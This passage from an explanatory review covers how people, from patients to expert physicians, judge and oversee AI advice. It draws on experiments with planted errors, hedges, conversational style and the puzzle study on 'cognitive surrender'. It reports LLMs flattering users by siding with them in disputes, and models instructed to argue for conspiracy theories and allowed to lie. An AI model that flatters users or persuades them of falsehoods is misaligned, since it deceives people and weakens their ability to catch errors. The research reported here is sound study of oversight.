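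Patients also seem to care whether a doctor judges independently of the AI, even when they see no disagreement between the two. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, 2026) reports two experiments in which members of the German public imagined visits to an eye doctor. In the first, they trusted the medical decision less when an AI suggested a diagnosis than when it only highlighted features of an image (5.00 versus 5.37 out of 7). In the second, this difference disappeared if the doctor had examined the images before looking at the AI's suggestion. Participants worried that a wrong suggestion could bias the doctor. If patients reason this way, a doctor who reached a view before seeing a chatbot's answer may be more convincing than one who only reacts to it.

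Neither the therapy experiment nor the scan experiment had a correct answer, so they can't show whether siding with the AI helped or harmed people. For the patient with the cough, it isn't obvious which choice is more cautious. Staying on the pill could prolong a side effect, while stopping it without a replacement could leave high blood pressure untreated. Unlike participants in the scan experiment, the patient can also show the doctor the chatbot's answer and ask why it might be wrong.

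## What the overseer's own expertise changes

Showing a doctor the chatbot's answer helps only if the doctor can tell whether it is right. Doctors should be better at this than patients because they can check the answer against what they know. But experts may also hold too firmly to their first opinion and dismiss advice that would have improved it.

### Professionals who discount advice

In their fourth experiment, Logg and colleagues compared 301 lay people from Mechanical Turk with 70 US national security professionals, most of them government employees or contractors. Everyone made four estimates, saw the same advice and could then revise. One estimate came from the photograph task. The other three were the chances that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American country, an EU country or the EU itself would impose sanctions over a cyber attack or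 cyber espionage by the end of that year, and that the UK would formally begin to leave the EU before July 2017. The advice on these three questions came from a forecasting tournament, and participants read either that it was the forecasters' average or that it was an algorithm's estimate.

Lay people again gave more weight to the advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, less than the usual figure of about 30%. The gap between the two groups was 0.60 standard deviations, about twice the average effect of the label.

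Logg and colleagues scored the three forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up a probability forecast's squared errors over the two possible outcomes. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete certainty in the wrong outcome. An 80% forecast implies a 20% chance that the event won't happen. If the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08, and if it doesn't, the score is 1.28. A 50% forecast always scores 0.50.

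When the advice was labeled as coming from a person, lay people and professionals were about equally accurate. When it was labeled as coming from an algorithm, lay people were more accurate. Logg and colleagues conclude that ignoring the algorithm made the professionals less accurate, but the advice varied in quality.

| Question | Advice (chance of happening) | Did it happen? | Brier score of the advice |
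|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla deliveries above 80,000 | 20% | No | 0.08 |
| UK begins to leave the EU | 54% | Yes | 0.42 |
| Sanctions over a cyber attack | 12% | Yes | 1.55 |

Someone who adopted all three forecasts would have averaged 0.68, worse than answering 50% every time. Ignoring the advice was a mistake on Tesla but probably not on sanctions, although few people could have known that sanctions would come two days before the deadline. We can't tell from an average over three events whether the professionals ignored advice indiscriminately or had good reasons in some cases, and three events are too few to estimate how much such caution usually reduces accuracy.

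The professionals and the lay group differed in more than expertise. All but three of the professionals were men, compared with about half of the lay group, and the professionals were seven years older on average. They could win an iPad, while the lay participants could win $10. Still, Logg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which experienced attorneys gave less weight to advice than law students did when estimating verdicts, so professional experience is a plausible cause.

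The professionals discounted the human forecasters too, so they weren't rejecting machines in particular. Physicians may also treat the two sources alike. A news report, *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), describes a randomised study of doctors who teach internal medicine. They rated AI consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's, and they adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed the advice came from. Lay readers in Reis and colleagues' studies, by contrast, marked medical advice down if they thought an AI had written it. The similar adoption rates could mean that the physicians judged the advice on its content, as an overseer should, or that they accepted both kinds without much checking.

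### Rejecting more advice or rejecting the wrong advice

Suppose an AI system drafts 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. A novice who rejects 10% of them at random will, on average, catch 2 wrong answers and throw out 8 right ones. A wary expert who rejects 40% at random will catch 8 wrong answers but throw out 32 right ones. A discerning expert who rejects 40% of the wrong answers and only 5% of the right ones also catches 8 wrong answers, but throws out only 4 right ones.

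Several studies have found experts who are wary of AI advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared how experienced tutors and people who had never tutored made tutoring decisions with suggestions from an AI system. The novices accepted more of the wrong suggestions, while the tutors rejected more of the right ones. Because the AI was usually right, the novices were more accurate overall. Tutors who worked with the AI did not outperform the AI alone.

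Radiologists show a similar pattern. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reviews research that found experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially if it contradicted their first diagnosis. Those who dismissed the advice were more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis. Novices are easier to mislead with wrong advice.

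Refusing to use AI at all can do the same harm. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), 101 US physicians worked on cases that generalists had originally sent to specialists for advice. They did better with access to GPT-5.4, or to any tool they liked, than with conventional resources alone. Those who chose not to consult an AI when they could did much worse than those who consulted one. Because the physicians made this choice themselves, other differences between them may explain part of this second gap.

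People who resist an AI's bad advice may just be less willing to take advice of any kind. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, re-analysed five public studies with 1,074 participants. In one, lay people judged art with an AI's help, and those whose performance held up best when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right.

Liu also separates resistance to wrong advice from knowledge of the subject. The method takes only the cases where the AI is wrong and compares people's accuracy before and after they see its advice:

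change = final accuracy − initial accuracy

Suppose wrong advice lowers a dermatologist's accuracy on a set of cases from 70% to 55%, and a lay person's from 40% to 25%. The dermatologist still gives far more right answers, but both have dropped by 15 percentage points. In the studies that Liu re-analysed, wrong advice lowered the performance of both the dermatology professionals and the lay art judges.

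### Professionals given deliberately wrong advice

The clearest evidence that experience can improve discernment comes from an experiment with mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

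| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, suggestion right (%) | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to give the correct rating, but they still gave a wrong rating more than half the time. They did not reject more of the right suggestions than the inexperienced ones did, so they were better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

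At these rates, a very experienced radiologist would correct between five and six of the 12 wrong suggestions among the last 40 mammograms and wrongly override about five of the 28 right ones. That makes about 71% correct overall, so even the best group would add almost nothing to the 70% from accepting every suggestion. An inexperienced radiologist would get about 62%. The table compares readings with right and wrong suggestions but includes none without a suggestion, so it can't show how much of the experienced radiologists' advantage came from already knowing the answers.

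Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a similar test with an LLM and 44 physicians in Pakistan, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one such case, a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and antibodies that pointed to myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the nerves and muscles. The altered recommendation suggested ALS, which is fatal, and cited an electrical muscle test that was not in the case.

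Physicians who received error-free AI recommendations chose the correct diagnosis 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those whose recommendations included errors. This gap understates the effect of a wrong recommendation because only three of the second group's six cases had a planted error. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the second group was right only about 62% of the time on the cases with errors. That loss is large, though smaller than in the mammogram experiment. Physicians here could ignore the AI, and they could check its recommendations against the symptoms and test results in the written case.

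Bihorac also describes a 2023 study of 457 US clinicians, led by Sarah Jabbour. When the clinicians saw AI predictions with a systematic bias, their diagnostic accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower than when they worked unaided. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to help.

Junior clinicians seem to miss most errors in AI-written text. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, reports a study of simulated encounters in which junior clinicians noticed only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o, and 13% of them noticed none. They did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher. Even if they never raised a false alarm, clinicians who miss this many errors would provide little protection.

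### Knowing about AI, and feeling knowledgeable

Many overseers fall somewhere between novice and expert. Some have taken a course on AI, are good with numbers or have read a lot about a subject. This partial knowledge could help them spot errors, or it could just make them more confident.

The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had all completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The planted errors still misled many of them. Ashoo concludes that the training made no difference, but Bihorac points out that everyone in the trial took the course, so nobody can tell how much it helped. Untrained physicians might have done worse. The trial does show that such a course isn't enough to make physicians catch errors reliably.

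Better self-knowledge might not be enough either. In one of the studies that Liu re-analysed, people were given a tutorial on logical reasoning. Afterwards, their confidence matched their performance more closely, but they did no better on the tasks. Someone can learn how often they are likely to be wrong without learning to recognise which answers are wrong.

People with higher numeracy scores gave the algorithm more weight in the photograph task, but people in Experiment 4 who said they were more certain of what an algorithm is gave less weight to advice from either source. One possible reason is that numeracy was tested while familiarity with algorithms was self-rated, and people who rate their own knowledge highly may also be more confident in their own estimates. Logg and colleagues adjusted for self-rated familiarity, so it doesn't explain why the professionals took so little advice.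 Neither result shows whether numerate people, or people who know about algorithms, are better at telling good advice from bad.

Feeling like an expert may be enough to make someone resist advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* classes people as experts or non-experts by their own rating, regardless of qualifications, and predicts that self-rated experts will discount even advice that is better than their own judgement. A patient who has spent years reading about blood pressure could therefore become as resistant to advice as a professional without becoming as good at spotting a wrong answer. An organisation choosing reviewers would learn more from a test with some planted errors than from asking candidates how well they know the subject.

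### Familiar cases and hard ones

Professionals are experts in only part of their profession. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians wrote treatment plans, read an AI's recommendations and could then change their plans. They kept their original plan in 22.1% of the ordinary clinic cases but only 7.5% of the cases that called for a specialist. On the specialist cases, their original plans followed 30.2% of the evidence-based recommendations, and their final plans followed 60.4%.

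Most of the changes were improvements, so the physicians were right to be open to advice outside their field. They also left out some of the AI's advice, because it listed every textbook test and referral while they had to consider time and cost. But a physician whose own plan covers less than a third of what the evidence recommends has little to compare the AI's plan with. If the AI had been wrong on those cases, the physicians might have been nearly as easy to mislead as lay people. This is tentative, because there were only nine physicians.

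*Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection* found a similar division among doctors who read prostate scans. It measured accuracy as the chance that a doctor would rate a randomly chosen scan with significant cancer as more suspicious than one without. With the AI, accuracy rose from 0.76 to 0.85 for general radiologists and from 0.74 to 0.84 for urologists. Senior radiologists scored 0.89 alone and 0.90 with the AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors were also less likely to consult the AI when they felt confident. This made little difference for the senior radiologists, who were already so accurate, but a less accurate doctor who felt confident would miss more of the AI's benefit.

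Senior specialists of this kind are best placed to check the AI because they can reach a good answer before they look at the AI's, so a disagreement gives them a reason to look again. A professional without an independent answer has to examine the AI's argument instead, which is much slower. Ashoo describes three stages of checking a medical answer: whether the cited sources exist and contain what the AI attributes to them, whether the AI has interpreted them correctly, and whether the conclusion follows and suits the patient. The last stage can require a physician to redo most of the reasoning, which few have time to do in a clinic.

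An expert's check also becomes less valuable as AI systems overtake experts on difficult cases. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's 2025 model o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex real cases, while twenty internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. A physician who often overruled such a system on cases like these would replace many right answers with wrong ones, unless they could tell when it was wrong.

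Expertise therefore protects most in cases that an expert sees often and can judge without help, though the very experienced radiologists' results show that even there the protection is incomplete. A patient who develops a cough just after starting a blood-pressure pill has good reason to check the chatbot's answer with a family doctor, who sees this problem often. If the problem is rare, the doctor's approval is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

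## How confidence, fluency and agreement affect trust

A patient who can't reach a doctor and knows no pharmacology can still notice how confident, detailed and friendly a chatbot's answer is, and whether it agrees with what they already suspected. When a person gives advice, these cues often indicate something about what that person knows, but they are less informative in an LLM's answer because an LLM can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

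### What readers infer from an answer

An LLM that chooses between possible answers gives each one a probability. Chatbots don't normally display these probabilities, but researchers can read them out. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probabilities with the judgments of 301 people in the US, who saw only the questions and the model's written answers and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions of high-school to professional level, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them.

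One of their measures, calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a reader judges 100 answers and gives 70 of them a 90% chance of being right, but only 42 (60%) are right. The reader gives the other 30 a 60% chance, and 15 (50%) are right.

calibration error = 0.7 × (0.90 − 0.60) + 0.3 × (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.24

The reader's confidence is therefore off by 24 percentage points on average. The other measure, discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. For this reader it is 54%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

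An overseer who has to catch errors needs discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and good calibration doesn't guarantee it. A reader who gave each of the 100 answers a 57% chance of being right would have a calibration error of zero, because 57 of them are right, but wouldn't know which ones to reject.

| Model and task | Discrimination, model's probabilities (%) | Discrimination, readers' estimates (%) |
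|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75.1 | 58.9 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 74.6 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 78.1 | 59.2 |

The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but readers could learn little of this from the text. Readers also tended to overestimate the answers' accuracy. People who thought they knew a topic were no better at judging the answers on it. For GPT-3.5, their calibration error was about 0.29, the same as everyone else's.

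Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's text doesn't reflect the model's uncertainty, though they tested neither. Companies train models on human preferences, and people prefer detailed explanations. A model also writes its explanation after settling on an answer, so the text most likely to follow is an argument for that answer, even if another answer was almost as probable.

A second experiment tested the effect of length, using explanations that were long (typically 115 words for GPT-3.5), short (34 words) or reduced to a nine-word statement of the model's confidence. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with discrimination of 54% for the long versions and 57% for the nine-word statements. Longer answers aren't always trusted more, though, as the LLM's legal advice in Schneiders and colleagues'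 study was shorter than the lawyers'.

### Hedges

The same experiment varied how sure the model sounded. Readers were least confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure", more confident with "I am somewhat sure" and most confident with "I am sure". People evidently understand these phrases, so models could use them to communicate uncertainty.

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In a simulated trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". "Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" are 32 points apart, though few people would say they mean different things. Some of that gap may be chance, because the percentages are all multiples of 4, which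 suggests only about 25 responses per phrase.

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedged AI answers to medical questions that most lay people can't answer. Their 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no questions and could use any source. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers adapted these from real Copilot answers, and half were correct. For one group, half of the AI's answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For another, half opened with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

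| Measure | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI (%) | 80.9 | 74.8 | 77.6 | 58.4 |
| Answered correctly (%) | 63.9 | 72.8 | 67.9 | 74.2 |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | n/a |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | n/a |

First-person hedges ("I'm not sure") reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear") had weaker effects that could be due to chance. This is only weak evidence that first-person hedges work and impersonal ones don't, because the two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. Within each group, participants agreed less with hedged answers than with unhedged ones, and the drop was larger for the impersonal hedge (from 84.7% to 70.9%) than for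 the first-person hedge (from 79.5% to 73.4%).

The hedges' benefit is also surprising, because the researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge was no sign that an answer was wrong. The AI was right on half of the yes-or-no questions, so simply rejecting its hedged answers would have been no more accurate than accepting them. The gain most likely came from participants' own research. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. People without the AI searched for almost every question and were the most accurate group. If so, hedges helped by prompting people to check a better source, and would have helped less if the AI had been more reliable than their searches.

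The first-person hedges that made participants more accurate also made them less willing to use the system, and one participant found it too "non-committal" to trust. Hedging may therefore be bad for business, and a company that measures success by how often users return has a reason to leave it out.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

A hedge would be more useful if it appeared when the model was likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the benefit by keeping only the judgements from their second experiment where the wording happened to match the model's probability, with "not sure" for low, "somewhat sure" for middling and "sure" for high. For all three models, readers' confidence in these judgements was closer to the model's accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

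The result is simulated, since no participant used a system whose hedges were reliable throughout. People using such a system might pay more attention to hedges once they learned that the hedges were informative, or they might stop noticing them.

However, matched wording did not make participants' own answers more accurate on the multiple-choice tasks, where they answered after seeing the model's answer. They could tell that the model was probably wrong but not which answer was right. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

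Suppose a model with accurate probabilities gives its chosen answer a 40% chance on a question with four options. The other three options share the remaining 60%, and none can have more than 40%, or the model would have chosen it. Someone with no other information should therefore accept the model's answer, even though it is more likely wrong than right.

The same reasoning applies when a system shows its confidence as a number. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people did better at classifying the sentiment of texts and answering questions when they saw the AI's numerical confidence. Ordinary readers can tell whether a text is positive or negative, so they can rely on their own judgment when the number is low.

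To see when a confidence score helps, suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions, showing 90% confidence on 60 and 55% on the other 40. It gets 54 of the first 60 right. A user can accept every answer or replace the 40 low-confidence ones with their own.

| Case | Right answers if user accepts all 100 | Right answers if user replaces the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers accurate, user right on 50% of the 40 | 76 | 74 |
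| Numbers accurate, user right on 70% of the 40 | 76 | 82 |
| AI really right on 80% of the 40, user right on 70% | 86 | 82 |

Users gain only in the middle case, where the AI states its accuracy correctly and they know something it doesn't. In the last case, an AI that understates its accuracy leads a fairly knowledgeable user to reject good answers. An AI that overstates its accuracy discourages users from correcting it.

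Users can get the extra knowledge from a doctor or a search engine. An accurate confidence score of 55% next to the chatbot's diagnosis would give the patient a good reason to call the doctor before changing pills, even though the patient still wouldn't know what is causing the cough. A patient with nobody to call would gain much less from the score.

Accurate confidence scores are hard to produce for a chatbot's answers. The probability that a model will write a particular sentence is different from the probability that the sentence is true. Kim and colleagues cite several studies that found LLMs overconfident, and in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments the models' probabilities were also somewhat too high on the multiple-choice questions. Asking a model to state its confidence in words or percentages is simpler than reading out its probabilities, but Steyvers and colleagues cite research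 that found it less accurate. People, including experts, also often misinterpret numerical uncertainty.

### A conversational manner

Unlike older systems, chatbots also hold a conversation. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether this makes people believe false health claims. They told 477 adults that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, which gave everyone misinformation. It claimed, for example, that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

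In a study described in a Russian news report, Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), participants saw either a highly conversational assistant or a plainer one. The conversational assistant greeted people, made small talk, referred back to earlier details and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if typing. Both versions made the same false claims.

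People found the false claims more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar trace this to what they call the negative machine heuristic, the belief that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. The conversational style weakened that belief, and trust was higher where the belief was weaker. The style did not make the assistant seem more accurate or objective, so it apparently raised trust by removing a reason for distrust. The link between the belief and trust is less certain than the effect of style, because the researchers could randomly assign the style but not the belief.

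The experiment also tested ways to make people check the claims. Participants either had no way to verify them, saw only a cue that the information might need checking, had to click a verification button before continuing, or could choose whether to click it. The cue alone made no difference, but people who used the button found the claims less credible. Of the 122 people who had the choice, 61 clicked.

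General warnings seem to have the same weakness as the cue. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people who read a misleading AI-generated article. A warning about AI text lowered people's trust in it in general, but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. A disclaimer had no effect either. Correcting the specific misinformation did reduce the article's influence.

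Liao and Sundar tested only false claims, so their results can't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true from false or simply more trusting. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 participants answered six factual multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that was right on three and wrong on three. They could check its answers anywhere online. About half got a neutral chatbot. The others got the same information in a warm style, with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the topic further.

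Warmth seems to have made participants more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, whether its answer was right or wrong. The odds of agreeing with the warm chatbot were about 2.1 times those of agreeing with the neutral one for wrong answers (p = 0.030) and 1.9 times for right answers, though the difference for right answers narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). For someone who would otherwise agree half the time, doubling the odds means agreeing two-thirds of the time. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases over-reliance, but agreeing more often lowers accuracy only when the chatbot is wrong and raises it when the chatbot is right.

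A chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked elsewhere, which depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two participants visited non-AI websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. An optional verification button may therefore mostly attract people who would have checked anyway.

Outside controlled comparisons, style may matter less than who is reading. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) found that US adults who used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about climate change rated its answers as more credible when the answers were more positive in tone and richer in content. However, credibility depended mainly on differences between people, such as age, familiarity with ChatGPT and acceptance of the scientific consensus.

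### Agreement with the user

A chatbot can also win trust by agreeing with the person who asks. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that, across 11 models, LLMs affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. They also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them on average.

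The researchers then ran two experiments on how people respond. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read an AI's verdict that they were either in the right or in the wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

| Measure | Change with the agreeing AI, imagined dispute (%) | Change with the agreeing AI, real conflict (%) |
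|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62 | +25 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28 | −10 |
| Rated quality of the response | +9 | +9 |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6 | +8 |
| Trust in the AI's morality | +6 | +9 |
| Willingness to use it again | +13 | +13 |

People whose AI agreed with them were more convinced that they were right, and they rated the AI as better and more trustworthy. They did not seem to notice the flattery, since participants were about as likely to call the agreeing AI "objective" or "fair" as the disagreeing one. A friendlier tone had no effect on how right people thought they were, so agreement can influence people even when the AI isn't friendly.

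The live experiment compared two extremes, though. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most people would expect a good advisor to fall somewhere in between. Participants preferred an AI that took their side to one that condemned them, but this doesn't show that they would prefer it to a balanced one. A difference of 6% to 13% in the ratings is also rather small for such a stark contrast. Participants in Maier and colleagues' study also found LLMs more sycophantic and more trustworthy than human advisors, but that doesn't show that one caused the other.

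Interpersonal disputes seldom have a verifiable answer, and people may be less tolerant of flattery when a mistake could harm their health. Still, a patient could easily invite agreement by writing "I think my new pill is making me cough". If the chatbot would have agreed with whatever the patient suggested, its answer only restates the patient's suspicion. A patient who doesn't realise this may treat the answer as a second opinion and become more certain than the evidence justifies.

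Cheng and colleagues warn that if users rate agreement highly, training on their ratings will produce models that agree more. They tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates of agreement may have changed since, but the incentive to train models that agree with users remains.

### When the cues track quality

Judging advice by its style is often reasonable. A person bluffing about blood-pressure pills will usually run out of detail sooner than a pharmacist, and someone who sounds sure may have checked. These cues have some value even with LLMs, since readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments did a little better than guessing. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that LLMs persuade people largely by supplying a lot of relevant evidence. If that evidence is true, a reader who finds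 a detailed answer convincing is responding to something that matters.

How much a cue is worth depends on how much more often it accompanies right answers than wrong ones:

odds after seeing the cue = odds before × (share of right answers with the cue / share of wrong answers with the cue)

Suppose an advisor is right 80% of the time. If the advisor sounds confident in 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, an answer that sounds confident has a 92% chance of being right. If the advisor instead sounds confident in 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, that chance is only 81%, so a confident tone is almost no evidence that an answer is right.

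Confidence, fluency and agreement stop being useful signs of accuracy when something else produces them. Training can reward confident or agreeable text directly, and the person who writes a model's instructions can also shape how it sounds. In four experiments, Costello and colleagues had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an LLM. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. Belief in the theory rose substantially when the model argued for it and fell substantially when the model argued against it, and true claims were not consistently more persuasive. Participants rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative and collaborative than the ones that debunked them, and trusted AI more afterwards.

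Those models were told to mislead people, unlike an ordinary health chatbot. Telling them to use only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Later corrections also reversed the effect on people's beliefs. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how often chatbots mislead people, but they show that readers can find false and true arguments about equally persuasive.

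Honest mistakes can be just as hard to spot when they come from plausible sources. Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions that LLMs had previously got wrong, but current models could answer most of them. The researchers had to write harder questions, for which sources gave conflicting or partly correct answers. One question in the final set asked which investment firm had recently committed $5 billion to a fund focused on India in 2025. No firm had, but the wrong version of the chatbot's answer named BlackRock and gave working links. The researchers had also edited the right and wrong answers to have a similar structure. A reader could catch the mistake only by opening the sources and noticing that none met every condition in the question.

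## Whether lay users catch wrong answers

Some wrong answers are easier to catch than the chatbot's claim about BlackRock, because the question contains everything needed to check them. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested whether people catch such mistakes.

### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists designed so that a wrong answer comes to mind first. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents.

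The three preregistered experiments had 1,372 participants, including 81 in an online repeat of Study 1. Participants with access to the chatbot (GPT-4o) could open it beside each puzzle, ask it anything and then type whatever answer they liked. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time.

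In Study 1, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory. Those without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with one solved 71.0% when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give a wrong one. These figures include puzzles on which participants never opened the chatbot, nearly half of the total. When they did open it, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if the advice was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People with a chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77 out of 100, compared with 65), and their confidence did not fall detectably when more of their puzzles came with wrong advice.

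In Study 2, about half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In Study 3, about half of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. The table shows how often people rejected the chatbot's advice once they had opened it.

| Condition | Rejected wrong advice (%) | Rejected right advice (%) | Gap (points) |
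|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 20.2 | 7.3 | 12.9 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 25.4 | 19.7 | 5.7 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 27.7 | 32.6 | −4.9 |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 20.0 | 12.4 | 7.6 |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 42.3 | 7.8 | 34.5 |

The gap between how often people rejected wrong advice and how often they rejected right advice measures error detection. Without pay and feedback, it was never more than 13 points. The gaps were about the same size in the used-car experiment, although participants there rejected far more advice overall. With a 30-second limit, people rejected right advice slightly more often than wrong advice. However, the researchers scored unanswered puzzles as wrong, which may have inflated the rejections of right advice. The effect of the time limit on the gap could also be due to chance.

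Time pressure made the chatbot more valuable when it was right. Without help, people solved 46.9% of puzzles with unlimited time and 32.6% with a time limit. Under the limit, people who opened the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of puzzles when its advice was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of who followed the chatbot. In Study 1, each standard deviation increase in trust multiplied the odds of following wrong advice by about 3.5, while each standard deviation increase in score on a two-minute reasoning test cut those odds by about three quarters. Reasoning scores did not predict who followed the chatbot in Study 2, but across all three studies combined, people who reasoned better, or who enjoyed thinking hard, lost less accuracy when the advice was wrong.

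### What "cognitive surrender" means

Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people use a tool, such as a calculator, but keep control of the reasoning. Across the three studies, when people opened the chatbot and its advice was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time, which the researchers count as surrender. They overrode it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, which the researchers count as offloading, and overrode it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time.

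This classification depends on the final answer, so it doesn't measure how carefully people checked the chatbot's reasoning. Someone counts as having surrendered even if they read the explanation carefully and found it convincing, or had already thought of the same wrong answer. The second case was probably common, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones the puzzles were designed to suggest.

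The comparison with people who had no chatbot gives a rough idea of how often wrong advice led people to miss puzzles they would otherwise have got right. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all puzzles, but participants opened the chatbot on only 52.8% of them. If the chatbot had no effect on people who left it closed, accuracy fell by 14.3/0.528, or about 27 points, on the puzzles where they opened it. People followed wrong advice about 80 times in 100, but on balance they got only about 27 fewer answers right. In most of the other cases, they would probably have got the puzzle wrong anyway.

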